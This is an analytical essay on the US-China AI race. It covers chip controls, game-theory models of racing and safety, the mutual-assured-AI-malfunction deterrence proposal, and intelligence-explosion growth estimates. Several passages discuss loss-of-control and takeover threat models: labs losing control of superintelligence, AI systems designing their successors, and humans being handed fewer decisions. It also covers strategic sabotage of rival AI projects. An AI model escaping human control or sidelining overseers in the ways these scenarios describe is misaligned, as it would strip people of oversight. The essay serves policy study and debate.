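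On the other hand, a leader with a long lead has more to offer. Washington could trade access to chips for inspections, for instance, and a follower that sees no hope of catching up may settle for the benefits of cooperation. Many countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on roughly these terms. But China has far more money and engineers than most of those countries had, and less reason to stop trying to catch up.

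The Chinese reaction so far has been hostile. Science and Technology Daily called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" because the two governments could have been discussing cooperation. When Amodei proposed in a September 2026 essay that the whole industry slow down, the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

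State newspapers might have said this about any American proposal, so the response of Chinese engineers is more informative. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, that spread widely in September. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He also wrote that he keeps doing work he expects AI to take from him because other companies' models would develop anyway if he stopped. Commenters on Chinese technology forums mostly agreed with him.

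Zhang thinks Chinese political analysts misread Amodei because they look for a commercial motive or a coordinated plot and miss that he sincerely believes democracies must lead. But his sincerity may not reassure them, because a rival acting on conviction is harder to appease with commercial concessions than one that only wants sales.

People in China who favour safety rules also lose ground. Transformer reports that when Washington published its AI strategy in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said its opening line, about a race for global dominance, had made their work much harder. According to the article, Beijing may not be running the race that Americans imagine. China's main AI plan is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence.

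### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding answered the paper in his newsletter, ChinAI. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he lists seven assumptions he considers unfounded. He repeats his argument that armies and economies absorb technology slowly, and notes that Anthropic's figure of "weeks" comes from a discussion of weapons development in the war in Ukraine.

Ding also mocks the timetable as "always two years away". In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and now the date is 2028. Anthropic's wording weakens this criticism, since it expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with 2027. Ding's better point is that the policy depends on the date. If AI takes ten years or more to change the balance of power, chip controls have time to backfire by pushing China to build its own supply chain, and their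 early benefits matter less.

Ding rejects the claim that China would win on adoption if its models were equal. Chinese companies use cloud computing at half the American rate, and in his view China also trails in sharing technology between civilian and military users. If he is right, the second scenario is less alarming than Anthropic suggests, because the United States would still lead in using AI even if the two countries' models were nearly equal.

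He grants that a Chinese Mythos might have reached the Chinese government first, since China has rules on reporting software flaws. He adds that the rules are vague about who must report, and that Chinese researchers still disclose flaws to others.

Ding's brief objections about cooperation bear most directly on the plan. He argues that tighter chip controls will undermine the safety talks that Anthropic says it wants, especially if governments come to rely on *on-chip verification*, which uses features of the chips themselves to check how their owners use them. This could monitor an agreement only if both countries used and trusted chips with those features, which is harder to achieve if controls drive China towards its own chips. Ding allows that the controls might still be justified, but he wants Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

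He is also unconvinced that a large American lead would be safer. He quotes a sentence from a well-known model of an AI race, according to which more teams make things worse at low capability but better at higher capability. That sentence is about the number of competitors, not the size of the lead, so it doesn't support his point, though the rest of the model is relevant to it.

### Whether a longer lead makes developers more careful

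*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster and $1-e$ if another team's AI works, where $e$ is the enmity between teams.

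Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under $s-\Delta$, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it expects $(1-e)s$. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the second team is indifferent:

$$s-\Delta=(1-e)s, \quad\text{so}\quad s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

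When the gap $\Delta$ exceeds enmity $e$, the leader can be completely safe. With enmity at 0.8, a gap of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.25, and a gap of 0.4 gives 0.5. In this model, a longer lead makes the leader more careful, as Anthropic claims.

But enmity matters as much as the gap. At a gap of 0.2, halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 also raises safety to 0.5. If chip controls then doubled the gap to 0.4 but pushed enmity back up to 0.8, safety would stay at 0.5.

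The relevant gap is also the one between the leading team and the second, whichever country the second is in. OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's Mythos on some hacking benchmarks, so Anthropic's nearest rival is probably American. A longer lead over China would leave the race between US companies as close as before, unless the US government used the time to regulate them. Anthropic argues, fairly, that a close race with China makes governments reluctant to regulate, but its list of measures doesn't include regulation.

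The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. With two teams, a team of capability $x$ then chooses safety $x/(1+e)$, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 0.8, a team with capability 0.9 chooses safety 0.5 however far behind its rival is, because neither team can see the size of the lead. Real AI developers are between the two cases, since they can test their rivals' released models but not their unreleased ones.

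In Armstrong and colleagues' model the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states with performance levels $k_1$ and $k_2$ compete, and state 1 wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)}$$

where $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when $m$ is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10 and over 99 per cent when it is 50. Higher decisiveness usually makes a disaster more likely, because a small cut in safety then buys a large increase in the chance of winning. When $m$ is close to zero, neither state cuts corners even if they are level.

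Anthropic's claim that a close race is dangerous depends on its claim that small leads are decisive. If Ding is right that AI will change the balance of power slowly, a close race is much less dangerous.

In this model, when states can see each other's capabilities, those that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close cut corners. In one example with high enmity, open information is safer up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. A long lead therefore reduces competition mainly when the follower knows about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s, when American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This example does not test the model, but it suggests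 a risk for a leader that keeps its best systems secret.

They also consider the case where the loser goes on to use the technology, so that its carelessness adds to the danger. Total risk rises, partly because each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness. This case seems closer to AI than a race that ends with one winner. A Chinese developer two years behind would still build the dangerous system eventually, and might build it in a hurry.

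*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a lagging state uses a technology before learning to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the paper as finding that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. This is a problem for Anthropic's plan, which would lengthen the gap by means that China considers hostile.

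*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a similar split. When the gap is large enough, in some cases the leader pauses, because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the follower races to overtake it. The leader's caution doesn't produce an agreement. Shrinking the prize for winning, by contrast, makes it easier for both to pause.

An experiment gives weak support to the idea that the two sides respond differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants, who chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players who were ahead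 chose it less often. The researchers had planned to test other hypotheses, which the results did not support, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only some of their analyses. The most consistent predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round.

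## Superintelligence Strategy and the case for sabotage or attack

A state that fears falling behind may also try to stop its rival by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that great powers would try to stop any country that came close to dominating the others through AI, and proposed using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

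### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think a state that had it alone could overwhelm other states as the Spanish conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. If the state lost control of its AI, everyone else would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether or not it could keep control of it.

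*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, for a situation in which any state that bids for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so no state should try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

Sabotage could range from covert interference with a project to physical damage to its facilities. A rival would begin with mild measures and move to harsher ones, showing its growing alarm and leaving time to talk at each step. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage. Their main candidate is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. They also want states to let each other see what they are building, and to avoid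 protecting it so heavily that rivals take the protection as a threat.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja (2025) explain that under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a rival's project before it is finished. They compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do. In the terms of the 1940s debate over attacking the Soviet Union, most such sabotage would be preventive, not preemptive.

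### When expecting to weaken makes a state attack

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10, so A expects 40 from fighting now. B is about to develop AI that will cut A's chance to 20 per cent. B will then expect 70 from a war and reject any settlement that gives it less, so A can get at most 30 by waiting and therefore attacks now.

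A permanent settlement that gave A 45 and B 55 would leave both better off than war, since each expects only 40 from fighting today. But B will have good reason to reopen the settlement once it is stronger, and A knows this. This commitment problem causes the war even though neither side misjudges the other's strength.

If B's AI cuts A's chance of winning only to 40 per cent, B will expect 50 from a later war and A will expect 30. A settlement could then give A anything from 30 to 50. If the two split the difference, A gets 40, the same as it would get by fighting now, so waiting is better for A only if it can bargain for more than that.

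In general, if A's chance of winning falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the stake is $S$ and war costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$, A is sure to do better by attacking when

$$(p_0-p_1)\,S > c_A+c_B$$

With these numbers, a fall of more than 20 percentage points is enough, or more than 10 if A expects to split the difference in later bargaining.

In the same example, the threat might restrain B. If B goes ahead with AI that cuts A's chance to 20 per cent, A attacks and B gets 40. If B stops at a level that cuts A's chance only to 45 per cent, splitting the difference gives A 45 and B 55, and A has no reason to attack. B gains from holding back only if A can see that B has done so.

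Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war. If a war would cost each side 50, the combined cost equals the whole stake, so even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat would not meet the condition for attack. Sabotage costs much less. Suppose it costs A 2, keeps the odds of winning a war even, and has a one-in-four chance of starting the original war, which would cost A 10. A then loses 4.5 on average, so sabotage is worthwhile if it prevents a lasting fall of five points.

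A's threat of sabotage is believable if A would lose little by carrying it out, but it is a weak deterrent if B would lose little too. Suppose B also loses only 2 if A sabotages its project, ignoring the chance of war. B ends up with 48 if its attempt fails and 80 if it succeeds, compared with 50 if it never tries, so it should try if its chance of success is above about 6 per cent. If A would respond with the war that leaves B with 40, B needs a chance above 25 per cent.

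Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, object that a state that stops its own project loses about as much as it would to sabotage, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state expecting sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. That is a reasonable argument that the threat would slow a project, but the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests a stronger effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect such threats to slow AI only temporarily.

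### What a lead of months does to the expected fall

The calculation so far assumes that A's weakness lasts. Suppose instead that B's AI cuts A's chance of winning to 20 per cent for seven months, after which A catches up and the odds are even again. Suppose also that the stake is a territory that yields its 100 points evenly over ten years, and that the two states divide each month's income according to the odds in that month. A then loses 30 per cent of the territory's income for seven months, which is less than 2 points. It would lose 10 points by going to war, so it waits.

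If B can use those seven months to permanently take a larger share of the territory, A loses up to 30 points and may attack after all. The length of the lead matters mainly because it limits what B has time to do.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, doubted that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, partly because the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could let the leader pull far ahead. A does not need to be sure of this. If A thinks there is a chance $q$ that B's lead will grow until A's odds are 20 per cent for good, and that otherwise the lead will fade harmlessly, A expects $50-30q$ from waiting. War is better than waiting when $q$ is above one in three, and sabotage with an expected cost of 4.5 is better than waiting when $q$ is above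 15 per cent. A short lead therefore discourages war more than it discourages sabotage.

Fearon, whose work on bargaining explains much of this problem, thinks AI would change the odds between nuclear powers much less than people fear. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people can. Fearon uses the term broadly enough to include superintelligence.

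To win a nuclear war safely, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's submarines, mobile missiles and bombers at about the same time. That would take thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together, so even a superintelligent planner could not reliably estimate the chance of success. The enemy could also add decoys and choose its movements at random. A near-perfect missile defence would face similar problems, and the enemy could look for ways to deliver a bomb without missiles.

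Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win the auction even if it is weaker. For example, North Korea's economy is tiny, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify an attack. He allows that the first state to use AGI on the battlefield might seize less vital territory, so time lags could matter in cases such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan.

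This is the best reason to think A's expected fall would be small. But a government acts on its own estimate of the fall, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the true rate of progress. Miles Brundage warns that a state which thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. Fearon doubts that leaders would often judge a nuclear first strike worth the risk, and worries more about fear on both sides during a crisis.

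### Two RAND models of the race

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also model the race as a game between two countries in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, but they leave out sabotage. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and gets $a$, and the other gets a smaller amount $b$ from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability $x$, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose $c$ because of the added risk of catastrophe.

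Accelerating against a slower rival is worthwhile when

$$(0.5-x)(a-b) > c$$

Abraham and colleagues use symbols without fixed values. For illustration, let $a$ be 100, $b$ be 20, $x$ be 0.3 and $c$ be 10. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| The country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Accelerate | 66 | 50 |

Each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and each gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both kept to the baseline pace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets only 46, so neither has a reason to leave the baseline pace while the other keeps to it. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because it will bear the shared cost either way and will get 30 by accelerating but only 14 by staying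 slow.

The condition depends on the gap between $a$ and $b$ as well as on the size of the shared cost. A short lead that gives the winner little lasting advantage moves $b$ closer to $a$. If $b$ is 60 instead of 20, the gain from accelerating alone falls from 16 to 8, which is less than the original cost of 10, so both countries can keep to the baseline pace. However, the model assumes that both countries start level and agree about the payoffs, so it is a poor guide to what happens when one of them is seven months ahead.

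Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the payoffs are those in the table, and each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. A country that breaks the agreement expects 66 if AGI arrives in that round, but 50 if it doesn't, because its rival then accelerates too. Ignoring the countries' gains from ordinary AI before AGI arrives, breaking the agreement gives a higher expected payoff only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above 62.5 per cent. A round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice and respond, so the agreement is weaker when AGI is near or cheating is hard to detect.

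Philip Root of RAND adds sabotage to the game in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The players are the United States and China, and both get the highest economic growth if they cooperate. If they play only once, the game is another prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

Root found that three additions make the rivalry worse: sudden "wonder weapons" based on AGI, repeated play, and the possibility of striking first. The finding on repeated play seems to conflict with the earlier RAND model, in which a threat to accelerate later can support an agreement. Both findings may hold, because successful sabotage could leave its victim unable to retaliate.

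Root also found that growing shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, could make cooperation on nonproliferation possible. In both this model and the 2025 model, cooperation depends on states fearing AI as well as each other. Neither model establishes how much the two governments fear AI.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind proposals for an American project to build superintelligence on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

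If both assumptions are true, China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project. The project's builders might also lose control of the AI, and the rapid progress needed to leave every rival behind would give them the least time to learn to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use the AI to seize power at home, which would defeat the project's purpose of defending democracy. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that a race is most dangerous when the reasons for racing are strongest.

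They call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to everything else but will race if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt. The standard payoffs, as given in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, are:

| The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
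| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Here a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 3, the threshold falls to one in nine. Katzke and Futerman argue similarly that an agreement does not need perfect inspections, because the dangers of a race make restraint so valuable.

One of their own examples suggests that states might need much more trust. In it, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. Both outcomes would be equally bad for the United States, so it builds. It would hold back only if it was more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and of a coup at home. If those raised the danger of building to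 40 per cent, being more than 60 per cent sure would be enough. States in a trust dilemma thus have a safe outcome to aim for, but they will reach it easily only if their leaders all think racing is very dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres and would look different from ordinary civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier work on arms control Katzke and Futerman rely on, are less hopeful about AI in general. In the RAND collection, they argue that civilian and military AI are so alike and so intermixed that inspectors would have to see military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable. Katzke and Futerman's hope therefore depends on inspectors still being able to tell superintelligence projects from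 the giant data centres that companies build for ordinary customers. They concede that spreading training over many sites could make control harder.

### Triggers, hidden progress and dispersed computing

RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that sabotage would ever have a clear trigger. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects AI to advance in many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one state can suddenly dominate. A government would have to decide which step was worth risking a war to stop. He fears that each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity and might attack by mistake.

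Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable trigger, and that a threat can work even if it is vague. The United States has hinted that it might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested that threat by taking down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, while a recursion would happen inside a company or government laboratory, and a rival would need to know how much of the research people were still doing.

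David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts expect it to take months to years. If so, rivals would have more time for sabotage but might also need it less, because a follower seven months behind might begin its own recursion before the leader's had finished. The follower would still be behind, by an amount that depends on how much automation speeds up research.

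Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critic Jason Ross Arnold that poor information about rivals' progress could lead to attacks, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not their proposal. They are right that a state could panic without having heard of MAIM. Still, a policy of sabotaging threatening projects makes it more dangerous to misread a rival's progress. It also gives states a reason to hide their work and finish before anyone notices. Mazarr expects that a state with superintelligence could block later attacks.

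The two sides also disagree about whether sabotage is feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that it is, because data centres are huge, hot and hard to put underground, AI companies have lax security, and chip supply chains are fragile. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Both may be right, since a data centre can be easy to find while the whole system is too large to disable. In that case limited sabotage is feasible but would only delay the rival, which could repair the damage and spread its computers more widely.

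Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and harden its AI facilities, and to exchange promises with China not to attack each other's projects. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also favours resilience over winning the race or slowing it down. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid extreme hardening, because a well-protected project would look like a bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if projects could resist everything short of missiles, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hardening is safer when a state is confident that its rival will not reach a decisive advantage, because a state without this confidence may see the rival's hardening as a reason to attack before it is complete.

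Any attack could escalate. Katzke and Futerman think a state might risk a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons because it expects both sides to avoid nuclear war. A ladder of measures gives the two governments chances to stop, as Hendrycks and Khoja intend, but it also makes the first step easier to take.

### Whether a close follower has less reason to strike

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a rival might not attack if it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. A close follower would give up that chance by starting a war, and the leader could sabotage the follower's valuable project in return. A state with no serious project has much less to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' AI projects or stealing their best models. The seven-month gap between the United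 States and China does not reassure Russia.

A short lead also makes sabotage more useful to the follower. Delaying American developers by seven months would let China draw level if it were seven months behind, but would still leave it 17 months behind if it were two years behind. The follower may therefore have less to fear from a short lead but more to gain from modest sabotage. The leader also has a motive for sabotage when the follower is about to overtake it.

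Katzke and Futerman do not find a close race reassuring either, because both states would put nearly all their effort into finishing first and have no spare time for safety. On balance, a close race seems a fairly good reason to expect the follower to avoid open war, but a poor reason to expect it to avoid covert sabotage.

Mazarr's reading of the American and Chinese governments in 2026 is consistent with a calmer view. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most accounts of Chinese officials suggest that they see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. But on that account, Chinese officials are calm both because they expect gradual progress and because they are close behind. If they came to believe that American AI systems were about to automate AI research, being only seven months behind would reassure them much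 less.

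## Whether automated AI research would let a small lead grow

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that it was "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there were a rapid intelligence explosion (condition quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). He thought a few months might then separate AI about as capable as a person from AI far more capable than any person.

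Amadori and colleagues explain the reasoning behind such claims. Once AI systems do most of the research, the ability of human experts no longer limits the pace, and better systems produce still better ones. Any gap between the leader and the others can then only grow, so a developer who automates research first can never be caught, even if its lead is small. Anthropic similarly told investors, in a pitch reported by TechCrunch, that it expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

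At the end of 2026, no developer had moved far ahead of the rest. Chinese developers were still about six or seven months behind, and Anthropic and OpenAI were close to each other. The forecast was about later models, so this doesn't refute it, but the case for a growing lead still rests mostly on a theory about what happens when AI takes over the research.

### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out this theory in detail. Chan's co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. The loop runs fastest through software, because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips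 take years of manufacturing and construction.

The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of research skill, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily tokens could do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this could be ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

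More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with an equation that economists use for innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ is the amount of research labour. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. When AI does all the research, $E$ is proportional to $A$, so the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$.

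Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the ratio $r = \lambda/\beta$, called the returns to research effort. If $r$ is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if it is below 1, progress slows down.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI research and got central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. On average $\lambda$ was 1.40 and $\beta$ was 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31 per cent, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine of them take

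$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^9}{1-0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The evidence on $r$ is thin. The 90 per cent intervals around the three estimates run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three areas $r$ could well be below 1. The data also come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have needed the extra chips. In that case, the true $r$ is lower than estimated.

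Other gaps in the data could make $r$ higher. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, and a smarter AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in each field, which could bias the result either way. On these figures, an $r$ above 1 seems somewhat more likely than not, but economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year, so their predictions for growth a hundred times faster deserve little trust.

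### What could slow the loop

Diminishing returns are already part of $r$, but Chan and colleagues describe three other frictions that the simple equation leaves out. The most serious is probably the need for computing power, because researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers can sometimes use very small trials to predict how a method will behave at full size, which would ease the problem, but small trials may reveal little about the largest models. Chan and colleagues think the data cannot yet settle this.

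Training data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers avoid this limit by training models on their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. AI research suits this method because an AI system can change code, run it and see whether it works better. Biology suits it less because feedback is slower and more expensive.

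Tasks that AI cannot do would also limit how much it speeds up research. If AI does 90 per cent of the work instantly and people do the remaining 10 per cent at their old speed, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person to respond. They expect competing companies to remove such delays by leaving people fewer and fewer decisions. These delays may therefore be temporary, though removing them would make it easier for a company to lose control of its systems.

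A large training run can last three months or more, so a company with a six-month lead is only about two runs ahead. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model or by finding ways to train with less computing, but Chan and colleagues do not know how much either method can help.

### A six-month lead when progress speeds up

Suppose two developers are identical except that one started six months earlier. If the quality of their AI software doubles every six months, the leader's software is always twice as good as the follower's. Now suppose that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before. With $\beta$ at 1.01, this corresponds to an $r$ of about 1.3. If each doubling instead takes 15 per cent longer than the one before, $r$ is about 0.8. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than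 the follower's when the leader completes a given doubling.

| Leader's doubling | Each takes 15% longer | Each takes the same time | Each takes 20% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Eighth | 1.3 | 2 | 11 |
| Twelfth | 1.2 | 2 | 69 |

The lead is six months in every cell of the table because the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, six months later. Amadori and colleagues' statement that the gap can only grow is true of the capability gap when $r$ is above 1, but the lead in months between identical developers does not grow.

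In the accelerating case, most of the growth in the leader's advantage also comes late. The leader reaches its fifth doubling after about 20 months, its eighth after 25 and its twelfth after 28. Its advantage rises from 4.4 times to 69 times in less than eight months, after looking fairly small for a year and a half.

This example doesn't account for the follower copying the leader's methods, which a formal model of a US-China pause includes. If copying let the follower stay three months behind instead of six, the leader's advantage at the twelfth doubling would be 16-fold instead of 69-fold. Copying would be harder if the leader kept its best systems secret.

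The two developers also have equal computing power, unlike American and Chinese companies, and chips matter more when AI does the research, as Anthropic argues. In Chan and colleagues' equation, a follower with 15 per cent fewer chips takes about a quarter longer for each doubling. At the leader's eighth doubling, the leader would be 29 times ahead instead of 11, and the follower would reach that point 12 months after the leader instead of six. With half the chips, each doubling would take more than two and a half times as long. These results support chip controls better than the record so far, which comes from years when people still did most of the research. But the equation treats chips only as a way to run more researchers, and it does not account for the follower copying the leader.

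Finally, the example puts no limit on growth, so the leader's software becomes infinitely good after 30 months, which is impossible. If progress stopped at the twelfth doubling, the leader would be 69 times ahead in month 28 and the follower would catch up in month 34.

So a lead of months could be decisive in Aschenbrenner's sense only if the leader could do something lasting with its advantage before the follower caught up. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a modest military lead might become decisive, and they warn that this prospect could tempt rivals to strike first. They also allow that even AI far better than people at everything might not speed up other technology much, since running physical experiments, obtaining special materials and complying with regulations all take time. A 69-fold advantage in software research therefore need not make a state 69 times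 stronger, and Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power apply here as well.

Beliefs about $r$ also affect which state wants a deal. A follower that believes $r$ is below 1 can wait, because it expects its disadvantage to shrink. A follower that believes $r$ is above 1 has good reason to accept a freeze early, while the leader is only twice as good, but a leader that believes the same has good reason to refuse. Both governments could therefore reject the same agreement if the follower expects automated research to narrow the gap and the leader expects it to widen the gap.

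Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win. China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs. In the example, the leader's victory would become obvious only a few months before it was complete. A follower that foresaw this would have little reason to wait quietly for the offer, and no way to hold the leader to its promise afterwards.

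### Simulations of a growing economic lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* examines what else could make a lead compound, in economies as well as in AI models. It starts from the observation that great technological leads have always eroded, as Britain's did in machinery and America's did in semiconductors. It models a leader and a follower that differ in AI capability, in how widely they use AI and in computing infrastructure.

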